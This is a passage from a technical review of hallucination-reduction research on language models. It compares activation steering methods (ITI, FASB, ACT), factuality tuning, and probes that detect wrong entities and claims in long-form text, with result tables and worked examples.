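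The result for Llama 2's medical answers held up best. In both versions, ITI removed about 19% of the claims, and most of those were wrong. Wrong claims fell by 40% in the first version and 32% in the second, while correct claims fell by 7% and 12%. That is a worthwhile trade for many medical questions, though some of the correct claims it removed may be important to a patient.

How well ITI performs depends on how much weight a reader gives to errors. If one wrong claim cancels out one correct claim, ITI improves both models' biographies and Llama 2's medical answers but makes Llama 1's medical answers worse. This holds in both versions of the paper. The measure is crude, since a wrong dose is worse than a wrong birthplace, but it gives more consistent results than precision does.

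In the preprint, Tian and colleagues wrote that FactTune-FS is the only method that can both increase correct claims and reduce wrong ones, relative to the fine-tuned model. The preprint's figures support this, since FactTune-FS improved both counts in all four comparisons, while ITI, DoLa and FactTune-MC never did. In the 2024 figures, however, ITI also improved both counts on Llama 1's biographies, from 13.54 to 13.68 correct claims and from 6.54 to 5.24 wrong ones. Tian and colleagues accordingly narrowed their statement to medical answers, where only the factuality-tuned models improved both counts.

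An increase of 0.14 correct claims is too small to call a gain, and the paper gives no margins of error. But removing a fifth of the errors without losing correct content would be a good result for a method that changes no weights. It also shows that steering doesn't have to make a paragraph less informative. Nobody has tried to find out why this happened on only one model and task.

### How far the test reaches

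The sample biographies in the paper are 60 to 110 words long. That is long enough to test whether a repeated edit helps with several facts in a row, but too short to show what happens after a page or two. GPT-4 judged ITI's text more fluent than the fine-tuned model's in 57% of 100 samples, compared with 16% for DoLa. This is some evidence that the small changes at each token don't add up to worse prose, at least over a paragraph.

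The starting model also makes ITI's task easier in one respect, because a model fine-tuned on error-filled text has plenty of room for improvement. In the 2024 test, Meta's unedited chat version of Llama 2 averaged 21.41 correct and 6.30 wrong claims per biography, while the fine-tuned Llama 2 with ITI averaged 13.30 and 5.56. The chat model wrote about eight more correct claims per biography and less than one more wrong claim. On medical answers, ITI had higher precision than the chat model, 69.0% against 61.9%. Tian and colleagues tried DoLa, but not ITI, on the chat model, and they didn't combine ITI with factuality tuning.

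FActScore both supplied the labels for ITI's directions and was used to grade the results, so the edit could pick up FActScore's bias towards the subject's own Wikipedia page along with accuracy. FactTune-FS has the same problem, and Tian and colleagues checked it by asking people to count the errors in 25 texts per model. The human counts also showed that factuality tuning helped, but on medical answers the improvement was 17.6 points, compared with 27.2 under FActScore. That gap of nearly 10 points is as large as ITI's best medical result. With so few texts, it may be partly due to chance, and it may not apply to ITI in the same way. But nobody checked ITI's answers like this, so the automatic score is the only evidence for its medical gains.

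### The ready-made edit on biographies

*Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests ITI on biographies without refitting it, as a baseline for the paper's own method. That method trains a second model to make false statements and steers the original model's token probabilities away from the second model's predictions. The baseline is the version of Llama 2 7B Chat that Li and colleagues released with ITI built in. Its ITI directions come from TruthfulQA, so this baseline is the closest thing to a test of whether an edit learned on short questions transfers to long answers.

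| Llama 2 7B Chat | Requests answered (%) | Claims per biography | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.5 | 45.7 | 63.8 |
| With ITI | 41.9 | 40.8 | 62.4 |
| With DoLa | 40.7 | 48.7 | 61.3 |

The edited model made fewer claims and was slightly less precise. Multiplying the number of claims by precision gives about 29 correct and 17 wrong claims per biography without the edit, and 25 correct and 15 wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither ITI nor DoLa improves the score, although Chuang and colleagues had reported gains of 12 to 17 points for DoLa on TruthfulQA.

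The fall in precision is weak evidence that the edit made the model less accurate, because the edited model also declined fewer requests. A chat model presumably declines most often when it knows little about the person, so the additional biographies were probably harder to get right. If the edited model wrote about everyone the unedited model wrote about, just as accurately, and also about some new people, a precision of about 50% on the new biographies would explain the whole fall. That figure is quite plausible, since the larger Llama 2 13B Chat answered 77% of the requests with a precision of 52.5%.

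The same reasoning doesn't explain the lower number of claims. Even if the additional biographies had contained no claims, the average would have dropped only to 40.9, and real biographies contain many claims. So on these assumptions, the edit made the model say less about people it already wrote about without the edit. Comparing only the people both versions wrote about would show whether this is true, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

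The poor result also can't be blamed on length alone, because the edit had little effect on short questions too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same edited model did no better than the original on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, scoring 37.0% against 37.6% on the strictest measure. Other tests likewise found little or no gain on this model's written answers. A better test of transfer would start with a model on which ITI clearly works, such as Alpaca, and ask it for biographies.

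Shorter output is a known side effect of steering models that describe images. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) varies the strength of two methods for making these models mention fewer objects that aren't in the image. One method also shortened the descriptions, while the other kept or sometimes increased their length but changed the distribution of tokens. The paper concludes that the drop in hallucination was a side effect of broader changes in how the models write.

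### Later tests mostly measure side effects

A few later papers score the facts in longer steered answers, but their edits serve other purposes. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024) edits hidden states to make base models follow human preferences, and uses FActScore to check whether this harms the factual accuracy of biographies. Precision fell from 45.8% to 45.2% on Mistral 7B and from 44.4% to 43.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. These small changes suggest that editing hidden states doesn't always make biographies much less accurate. They provide little evidence on whether an edit aimed at truth would improve accuracy.

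In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) steered models to adapt explanations of up to 200 words to groups such as philosophers or game developers. They built each vector from the activations for descriptions of how the group writes and what it knows, such as "I understand game development", minus the activations for the negated descriptions. They chose the layers and the strength on 100 questions, then tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 697 others. They therefore tuned the edits on answers of the same length as those they tested, which was not the case for the ITI model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

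Fichtel and colleagues found a trade-off between fitting an explanation to its readers and keeping it factual, although their own method largely maintained factuality. Part of the trade-off may come from the scoring. An explanation that compares DNA to a game's source code contains claims that no encyclopedia article on DNA will support, even if the comparison is sound. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) also reports occasional small inaccuracies in models steered to follow formatting and wording instructions. These were measured with yes-or-no questions about each answer's quality, not by checking atomic claims.

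No one appears to have published a repeat of Tian and colleagues' ITI comparison on a model released in 2025 or 2026, either with biographies or with LongFact, a 2024 set of prompts that ask for long factual answers on many topics. New papers still use ITI as a baseline, but usually on shorter tasks. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) lists ITI's TruthfulQA scores but leaves its biography columns blank. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) compares ITI with newer methods on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true continuation of a news or Wikipedia text than to false ones. *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes ITI results on biographies, but the figures are the same as Zhang and colleagues', so they don't count as a second test.

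The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen3.5 4B, a small model from 2026. The models wrote biographies of 50 people, with a limit of 512 tokens each. In Hindi, the two methods produced nearly the same gain in precision, from 27.5% to 32.4% and 32.9%. But the first cut the number of correct claims per biography from 3.2 to 2.7, while the second raised it to 3.6. Even in English, only 41% of the unmodified model's claims were correct, so a steering method would have had many errors to remove.

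## Reading factual errors from hidden states inside long texts

ITI adds the same shift to the model's activations at every token, and in several tests on biographies and medical answers it removed correct claims along with wrong ones. A more selective method would act only where the model makes errors, but it would need a signal that locates them within a long, mostly correct text. A probe could provide this signal because it can score every token while the model writes.

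Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, ran the most detailed test of this idea. They looked for wrong entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, rather than wrong claims, because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens, while an atomic claim usually paraphrases words that may be spread over a whole sentence.

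### Labelling the entities

Obeso and colleagues added about ten times as many new prompts to the 2,280 in LongFact. The new prompts include questions on a thousand narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about well-known American court cases. The researchers told the models to give as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gave them many chances to make errors. Answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

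Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and marked them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. An entity had to be right in its context, so a real university counted as an error if the person described had never worked there. Labelling one answer cost about 70 cents.

The labels are far from perfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unaltered parts. At these rates, in a text with 45 correct entities and 5 wrong ones, Claude would flag about 7 correct entities and 4 wrong ones, so most of the "errors" that a probe learns from would be correct entities. The real training texts probably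 had a higher share of mistakes, since the prompts tended to elicit them, but the paper's detection scores still measure agreement with Claude rather than with the truth.

### From entity labels to token scores

Each token in a hallucinated entity gets the label 1, and every other token gets 0. The linear probe computes a probability pᵢ for each token i with the formula given earlier, using the token's hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way up the model.

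The trouble with these labels is that an entity is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe that has to raise the alarm on "born" would learn the wrong lesson. The training loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max of pᵢ over the tokens in s)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label y. The first sum runs over all tokens, with a weight cᵢ of 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest. The second runs over entities s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each one. It is small when the probe gives a high score to at least one token in each wrong entity and low scores to all tokens in each correct one. The weight ω is 0 at the start of training and 1 at the end.

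Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe. It adds low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to the layers below the probe to make errors easier to detect from the hidden states. But the adapters also change what the model writes. Without a safeguard, they cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions brought accuracy back to 71.2% and barely reduced detection performance.

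Suppose a model writes, "Born in Warsaw in 1867, Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel in 1905 and won the Chemistry prize in 1912." Both prize dates are wrong. The table illustrates the scoring with invented probe scores for five of the entities. Any score above 0.5 raises an alarm.

| Entity | Token scores | Highest | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Wars 0.05, aw 0.08 | 0.08 | correct | no alarm |
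| 1867 | 186 0.10, 7 0.22 | 0.22 | correct | no alarm |
| Henri Becquerel | Henri 0.12, Bec 0.55, querel 0.30 | 0.55 | correct | false alarm |
| 1905 | 190 0.15, 5 0.81 | 0.81 | wrong (1903) | hit |
| 1912 | 191 0.10, 2 0.40 | 0.40 | wrong (1911) | miss |

The probe catches one of two errors, a recall of 50%, and raises a false alarm on one of three correct entities, a rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch both errors without adding false alarms. Raising it to 0.6 would remove the false alarm but still miss 1912. Averaging the token scores instead of taking the highest would give 1905 a score of 0.48, just under the original threshold.

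Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a random wrong entity scores higher than a random correct one. The example has six pairs of one wrong and one correct entity, and the probe ranks five of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

Pooling the hidden states of everything written so far would make factual errors harder to detect. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that in long chains of reasoning, each new step contributes less and less to the pooled state.

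A score comes too late to prevent the error it detects, because the model computes a token's hidden state only after choosing that token. In the example, the score of 0.81 comes after the model has written the 5 of 1905, so the software would have to delete the date or correct it afterwards. Preventing the error would require a probe that predicts it from earlier tokens.

### Detection scores in long and short answers

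Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with three measures of uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity measures how improbable the chosen token was under the model. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten continuations from the start of an entity, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much the meanings varied. The table shows the best of the three in each test. Recall is the share of wrong entities that the probe flags when it also flags 10% of the correct ones.

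| Model and test | AUC: best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Recall: linear | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongFact | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 59% | 68% |
| HealthBench | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 58% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 76% | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% | 95% |
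| Gemma-2-9B, LongFact | – | 0.82 | 0.87 | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LongFact | – | 0.84 | 0.89 | 54% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, LongFact | – | 0.85 | 0.89 | 58% | 68% |

Hidden states are most useful for detecting errors in long texts. On short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy does slightly better than the linear probe. In long texts, uncertainty measures do far worse than the probe, probably because the model has many ways to phrase what comes next and the measures don't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. Asking the model directly whether one of its sentences contains a hallucination also works less well on long answers, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia.

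The probes also do worse on long texts than on trivia, partly because of how the trivia questions were chosen. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removed the borderline cases, which remained in the long texts. Label noise accounts for some of the rest of the gap. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 long answers, the measured AUC of the same Llama-3.1-8B probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923.

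The probes from Obeso and colleagues did equally well on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations kept out of training, which is encouraging. But the training prompts also covered medicine, and the test used only single-turn conversations, so it provides no evidence on whether the probes work in extended dialogue.

A more complex probe doesn't seem to help much with long texts. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a small neural network instead of a linear formula on the same kind of annotated answers, using Qwen2.5-7B. At a 10% false-alarm rate, recall rose from 68.9% to 70.2% on LongFact and from 73.5% to 77.0% on HealthBench. The gain was large only on TriviaQA, where recall rose from 17.3% to 68.9%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because they are per token, and most tokens in a long text are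 easy to identify as correct. The paper also repeats its AUC figures in the accuracy column, presumably by mistake.

### Probes trained on short answers miss more in long texts

Labelling trivia answers takes much less work than checking every entity in a long text, so a probe that could learn from trivia alone would be useful. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either trivia or long texts and tested them on both. On trivia, the probes trained on long texts came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on trivia. On long texts, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC lower than those trained on long texts, and adding more trivia data didn't close the gap.

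This matters for steering because many steering vectors, including ITI's original directions, come from short answers. If a direction learned on short answers detects errors less reliably in long ones, steering with it may well be less effective there too. Obeso and colleagues didn't test whether it is.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found much worse transfer. They trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. They scored each probe on how well it ranked answers by their likelihood of being wrong, with 1 for the best possible ranking and 0 for a random one. On short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on the middle layers scored 0.63 when trained on the same dataset and 0.46 when trained on a mix of other datasets. On longer answers, which were news summaries and replies to medical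 research questions, the same change in training data lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.03. The drop was smaller, from 0.33 to 0.14, when a language model graded the longer answers instead of an automatic consistency score.

Stacey and colleagues give each answer one score, averaged over its tokens, while Obeso and colleagues score each entity. A wrong name in an otherwise correct summary could easily have little effect on the average. Obeso and colleagues also trained on an unusually broad set of topics. Both groups, however, found that a probe can seem accurate on data like its training data but lose much of that accuracy on longer text.

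Stacey and colleagues also looked for the reason. New probes trained separately on each dataset still worked reasonably well, so the hidden states still carried the information, but their relation to correctness changed from one dataset to another. This is a problem for steering with a fixed vector, which works only if the same direction means "more accurate" everywhere.

These probes do worse on texts that must follow a supplied document. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Mistral-7B on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries based on source texts. Linear probes on four of the model's layers reached an AUC of at most 0.57, and a more complex probe reached 0.64. A set of 33 features that don't use the hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.83. Four layers may not be enough to find the best signal, but the result suggests that a probe that finds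 false statements about the world may not find unfaithful statements in a summary.

### Scoring whole claims

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, probed atomic claims instead. GPT-4o-mini splits a finished text into claims and rewrites each one as a sentence that makes sense on its own. A language model then reads the sentence, and the probe classifies the hidden state at the sentence's last token. On Llama-3.1-8B, probing the last token gave a validation AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the first token, before the model has read the claim.

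Labelling claims covers a kind of error that labelling entities doesn't, because a phrase like "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even when the institution and the year are real. Claude handled such cases by labelling the whole phrase, which worked but stretched the idea of an entity.

The disadvantage for steering is that the probe uses hidden states from a model reading a tidy restatement afterwards, not those from which the model wrote the text. Each claim also gets only one score, so *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) leaves such probes out of its comparison of token-level detectors. A claim-level score can help a reader decide which sentences to check, but it doesn't identify the token at which the software should intervene.

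Han and colleagues trained their probes on LongFact answers and tested them on biographies of 30 people. The AUC rose slowly with model size, from 0.73 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.76 for one with 405 billion. These scores are lower than those in the table above, but the units, labels and test texts differ.

The main advantage of these probes is that they need less computation. The best competing methods sample up to ten more answers to the same request and check which claims recur. The probe was about as accurate with up to 100 times less computation, since it needs only one pass through the model per claim. The 100-fold difference is relative to the most computationally demanding alternative on the largest model. Every method in the comparison, including the probe, relies on GPT-4o-mini to extract the claims. A token-level linear probe skips that step and reads states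 that the model computes anyway.

In both papers, a probe on one model could check another model's text. Llama-3.1-8B's probe scored 0.77 on claims by the 405-billion-parameter model, slightly higher than on its own model's claims. On claims by GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states outsiders can't access, it scored 0.65, and the largest Llama's probe reached only 0.71. Obeso and colleagues found smaller losses, typically 0.02 to 0.04 AUC, when they applied their LoRA probes to text by any of the other four models. Probes on larger models detected errors better, and errors were easier to detect when a smaller model had written the text.

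### False alarms in a text with 50 entities

False alarms add up over a long text, even at a 10% rate that seems tolerable for a question with one answer. A probe as good as the better LoRA probes catches 70% of wrong entities at that rate. In a text with 50 entities, nearly all correct, it would wrongly flag about five.

| Wrong entities out of 50 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real errors |
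|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 3 | 82% |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 13% |

Every row uses the same probe, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct as the writing model improves. In the row with five errors, an intervention that acts on every alarm would affect more correct entities than wrong ones. This is harmless if the intervention only looks up a correct date a second time, but not if it deletes the date or pushes the model towards a different one.

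A 10% false-alarm rate is also too high for a simple rule that stops generation at the first alarm. If false alarms are independent, a text with 50 correct entities and no errors has only a 0.5% chance of passing without an alarm (0.9⁵⁰). The rate would have to fall to about 1.4% for half of such texts to pass, but Obeso and colleagues report recall only at 10%. Real false alarms probably cluster on certain subjects, which would let more texts through.

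The evaluation scores only the entities that Claude marked, but software that monitors a model while it writes has no such marks. It has to check every token, including thousands of ordinary words that could also cross the threshold and set off alarms. Systems that act on a probe therefore have to handle many triggers per text. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which mainly uses probe scores to train models, allows up to 30 interventions in a single answer.

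### Stopping when the probe raises an alarm

Obeso and colleagues tested one way of acting on the signal, but only on short questions. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and the software stopped an answer and replaced it with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

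Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions attempted shows what happened to the correct answers.

| Model | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 61% |
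| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 71% |

Stopping the answer at an alarm removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also about half or more of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical for real use. It may be acceptable where a wrong answer does serious harm, but stopping can't produce any additional correct answers. The same rule would be worse in a long text, where one alarm would end an answer containing dozens of correct facts. Dropping only the suspect detail would be better, but Obeso and colleagues didn't try that.

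### Why a good detector may not be a good lever

Even an accurate probe may be tracking something that accompanies errors without causing them. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises whenever the subject is obscure. Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so a probe that relies on this number would find errors fairly well. But lowering the number wouldn't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a date. It might make the model treat the subject as familiar and write an exact date where it would otherwise have hedged.

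A probe can detect an error from a hidden state that didn't cause it. The probe may read the state at the last token of a wrong entity, which the model has already written, so that state can't have caused the error. And when a probe on one model finds errors in another model's text, the states it reads didn't produce that text. The model that wrote the text may have a similar signal that does influence its words, but showing this requires changing the signal and seeing whether the words change.

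Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, made such a change on short questions. They asked Gemma-2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two perfectly from the fifth layer up (AUC 1.000). But adding the difference between the two groups' average states during generation made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. A direction built from the output weights of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing refusals on questions about real things.

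In that experiment the right response was always to decline, because Norlandia has no capital. Making a model decline is easier than making it produce the right fact. *HACK* (2025) separates errors that models make despite having stored the answer from errors they make because they haven't. An accurate probe may flag both kinds, but an edit can recover the answer only in the first. The TriviaQA experiment by Roy and colleagues corrected no errors, which fits this explanation. They conclude that systems should abstain or search for evidence when a probe flags an error.

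There is some evidence in the other direction. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA adapters only to detect errors, but noticed that a few models with lightly regularised adapters became more cautious. Asked about collagen for knee arthritis, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B cited several papers and then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. These examples are hand-picked. The adapters also change the model's weights, so this isn't steering in the usual sense.

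Han and colleagues went further and edited hidden states directly, in an experiment that takes up two pages of their appendix. For each of four models they used the probe's weights to choose five "factuality neurons", single numbers in the hidden state that tend to differ between supported and unsupported claims. During generation they fixed each one at an extreme value on the supported side, about two standard deviations beyond the average for supported claims. FActScore precision on biographies rose in every model:

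| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.6 | 62.7 |

On LongFact, the F1 score, which also rewards coverage, rose from 53.8 to 55.3 for the smallest Llama and from 58.8 to 62.2 for the 8-billion-parameter one. So at least on that test, the gain doesn't come simply from making fewer claims.

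This experiment directly tests what an intervention in long text should achieve, and the result is positive, but each figure comes from only ten biographies or ten topics. The unedited Llama-3.1-70B has a precision of 71.4% on the paper's main test set, almost 15 points above its score on these ten people, so the choice of people made more difference than the edit did. Using the same ten before and after removes some of this noise, but Han and colleagues generated the texts by random sampling, so two runs of the unedited model would also have differed. They report a statistically significant improvement, but their test uses the six averages as its data points. They also don't say how many claims the edited biographies contain, or what happens when they fix five randomly chosen neurons instead.

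## Intervening only where the hidden state signals an error

Han and colleagues held five neurons fixed at every token, whether or not the model was about to make a mistake. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) introduced Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), which edits the hidden states only after a probe flags an error. Because the probe flags the error too late to prevent it, FASB also deletes the last few tokens and has the model rewrite them with steering.

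The experiments on FASB and the other methods in this section used only short answers. Intervening only where the hidden state signals an error seems ideal for a longer text with a few mistakes, such as a biography with some wrong dates, but the published version of FASB can intervene only once per answer.

### Deleting ten tokens and trying again

FASB starts like ITI, with one probe per attention head, and keeps the 24 heads whose probes are most accurate. Generation then follows a loop:

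1. The model writes a token without any edit.
2. The software applies the probes to the chosen heads at that token and computes p, the average over the heads of 1 minus the probability of "true".
3. If p is no higher than a threshold β, the model carries on.
4. If p is higher, the software deletes the last s tokens and sets the intervention strength to r = p·α.
5. The model continues from there with rθ added to each chosen head's output, where θ is the weight vector of that head's probe.

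The main experiment used s = 10, β = 0.4 and α = 60. Checks begin at token s, so there are always enough tokens to delete.

Suppose the model has written "Penicillin, an antibiotic made by a mould, was discovered in London in 1928 by Louis Pasteur", and that each word is one token. At "Pasteur", the 16th token, two probes give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 that the answer is true, so the average probability that it is false is p = (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. The software deletes the last ten tokens, which leaves "Penicillin, an antibiotic made by a", and sets r to 0.55 × 60 = 33. If the steering works, the new sentence ends with "Alexander Fleming".

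Going back two tokens would have removed only the name "Louis Pasteur". Going back ten also removes "London" and "1928", which were correct and must now be generated again under steering. Without backtracking, the model would have to continue from the wrong name, and steering could at best make it correct the name afterwards.

After the first alarm, FASB's published algorithm stops checking the hidden state and steers every token to the end of the answer with the same value of r. From then on, it applies a constant intervention, like ITI.

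### Results on TruthfulQA

*Steering When Necessary* evaluates written answers from Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA. The table gives combined truth and informativeness scores for FASB, two baselines and several variants.

| Version | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 66.5 |
| ITI | 76.1 |
| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB without backtracking | 62.1 |
| FASB, deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
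| FASB, same strength after every alarm | 82.1 |
| FASB, restarting the answer at an alarm | 81.6 |
| FASB, checking only the finished answer, then restarting | 82.0 |
| FASB, using the difference of means | 83.9 |

FASB beat ITI by 4.5 points because more of its answers were informative (85.8% compared with 80.6%), although its truth rate was slightly lower (93.9% compared with 94.5%). Adapting the intervention strength to the size of p helped on multiple-choice questions but not on written answers.

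The method in the last row uses the difference of means instead of the probe's weights, and a simple similarity score instead of the trained probe. It did best, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about directions. Roy and colleagues gave two possible reasons why their steering corrected nothing. The probe's direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a single push of fixed size may be too crude. FASB's results are compatible with the second reason, at least on questions about myths, where the model often has the right answer available.

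Backtracking made the largest difference. Scores generally rose as the backtracking distance increased from 2 to 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the two variants that restart the answer scored higher still. Since the answers were only a sentence or two long, this may just mean that steering works best from the first word. The steering strength also had to be chosen carefully, because at α = 100, 97.8% of answers were true but only 18.5% were informative.

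For other models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the paper reports gains on multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't write an answer. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went from 50% to 69% on the strictest measure. With probes trained on TruthfulQA, FASB also helped Llama 2 7B Chat choose between given answers to Natural Questions (from 49.5% to 59.3%, compared with 56.5% for ITI) and TriviaQA (from 61.2% to 67.6%, compared with 66.5% for ITI).

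### An alarm in nearly every answer

The paper says that FASB leaves correct answers alone, but the reported figures suggest that it intervenes in almost every answer, even though two thirds of the unedited model's answers were already true. At a threshold of 0.4, FASB raised an alarm in 407 answers: 304 within the first ten tokens, 94 in the next ten and 9 between tokens 20 and 50. The paper doesn't give the total number of answers, but it was probably 408 or 409, half of TruthfulQA, because the evaluation used two-fold cross-validation. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 added only 7 alarms to the previous 400, so the count had apparently reached its limit.

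FASB first checks an answer at the tenth token, and an alarm at that point makes the model start the answer again. This happens in about three quarters of the answers, so FASB steers them from the first word, with a strength based on a single reading. Setting the threshold to zero, so that every answer triggers an alarm at the first check, gives a combined score of 78.2%, only 2.4 points below the best setting.

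The probes were trained on the last token of complete answers, which may explain why they signal errors early. They mostly gave probabilities of truth between 0.3 and 0.5 when applied to TruthfulQA questions without answers. This puts p between 0.5 and 0.7, which is above the threshold before the model has written anything.

With a higher threshold, FASB intervenes less often and the combined score drops. At 0.6, it intervened in 352 answers, usually after the 20th token, and the score fell to 63.3%. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 gave identical results, with a score of 54.9%, presumably because FASB never intervened. If so, the answers should match the unedited model's, but 84.4% were informative, compared with 99.5% for the unedited model in the main table. There was probably an unreported difference between the set-ups. If 54.9% is the right baseline, FASB gains 26 points instead of 14, and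 steering without backtracking is better than doing nothing, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

These experiments show that steering a short answer from its start improves it. They give little evidence about whether a probe can pick out the one wrong name in a paragraph, which long texts require.

### Varying the strength and direction at every token

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, do without an alarm. Their method, ACT, recomputes the push at every token, and it uses several directions because TruthfulQA mixes different kinds of error, such as logical fallacies and mistaken identities. They compute a difference of means for each question, sort the results into clusters and train separate probes for each cluster. The output a of a selected head becomes

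a′ = a + α Σ꜀ (1 − p꜀(a) + β) v꜀

where p꜀ is the probability of truth according to cluster c's probe, v꜀ is that cluster's direction, and α and β are constants. ACT doesn't pick one direction. It adds them all, each with its own weight, and pushes harder where a probe finds less truth. A positive β keeps the push from ever falling to zero.

On LLaMA-7B, ACT raised the combined TruthfulQA score from 23.1% to 42.3%. Most of that gain came from using several directions instead of one. At fixed strength, one direction reached 27.6% and several reached 40.4%. Adapting the strength added about 2 points to each, bringing them to 29.7% and 42.3%. ACT also changed the model's predictions on other text by 0.24 nats per token, compared with 0.79 for the difference-of-means version of ITI, a gap that could matter over hundreds of tokens.

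Ten human evaluators also found that ACT made LLaMA-7B more truthful, but by less than the automatic judge found. They rated 23.4% of its answers true without ACT and 47.9% with it, while the judge gave 24.0% and 58.0%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the evaluators found a slightly larger gain than the judge did. ACT helped less on the largest model, LLaMA-65B, which was tested with example answers in the prompt. Its truth rate rose from 58.1% to 72.3%, but its combined score rose only from 48.8% to 50.4% because the steered model gave more uninformative answers.

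FASB's advantage over ACT is smaller than *Steering When Necessary* suggests. The paper lists ACT at 28.8% on the strictest multiple-choice measure, which matches the published result for LLaMA-7B, but FASB used Llama 2 7B Chat. For that model, Wang and colleagues report 36.7% for ACT, still well below FASB's 48.7%.

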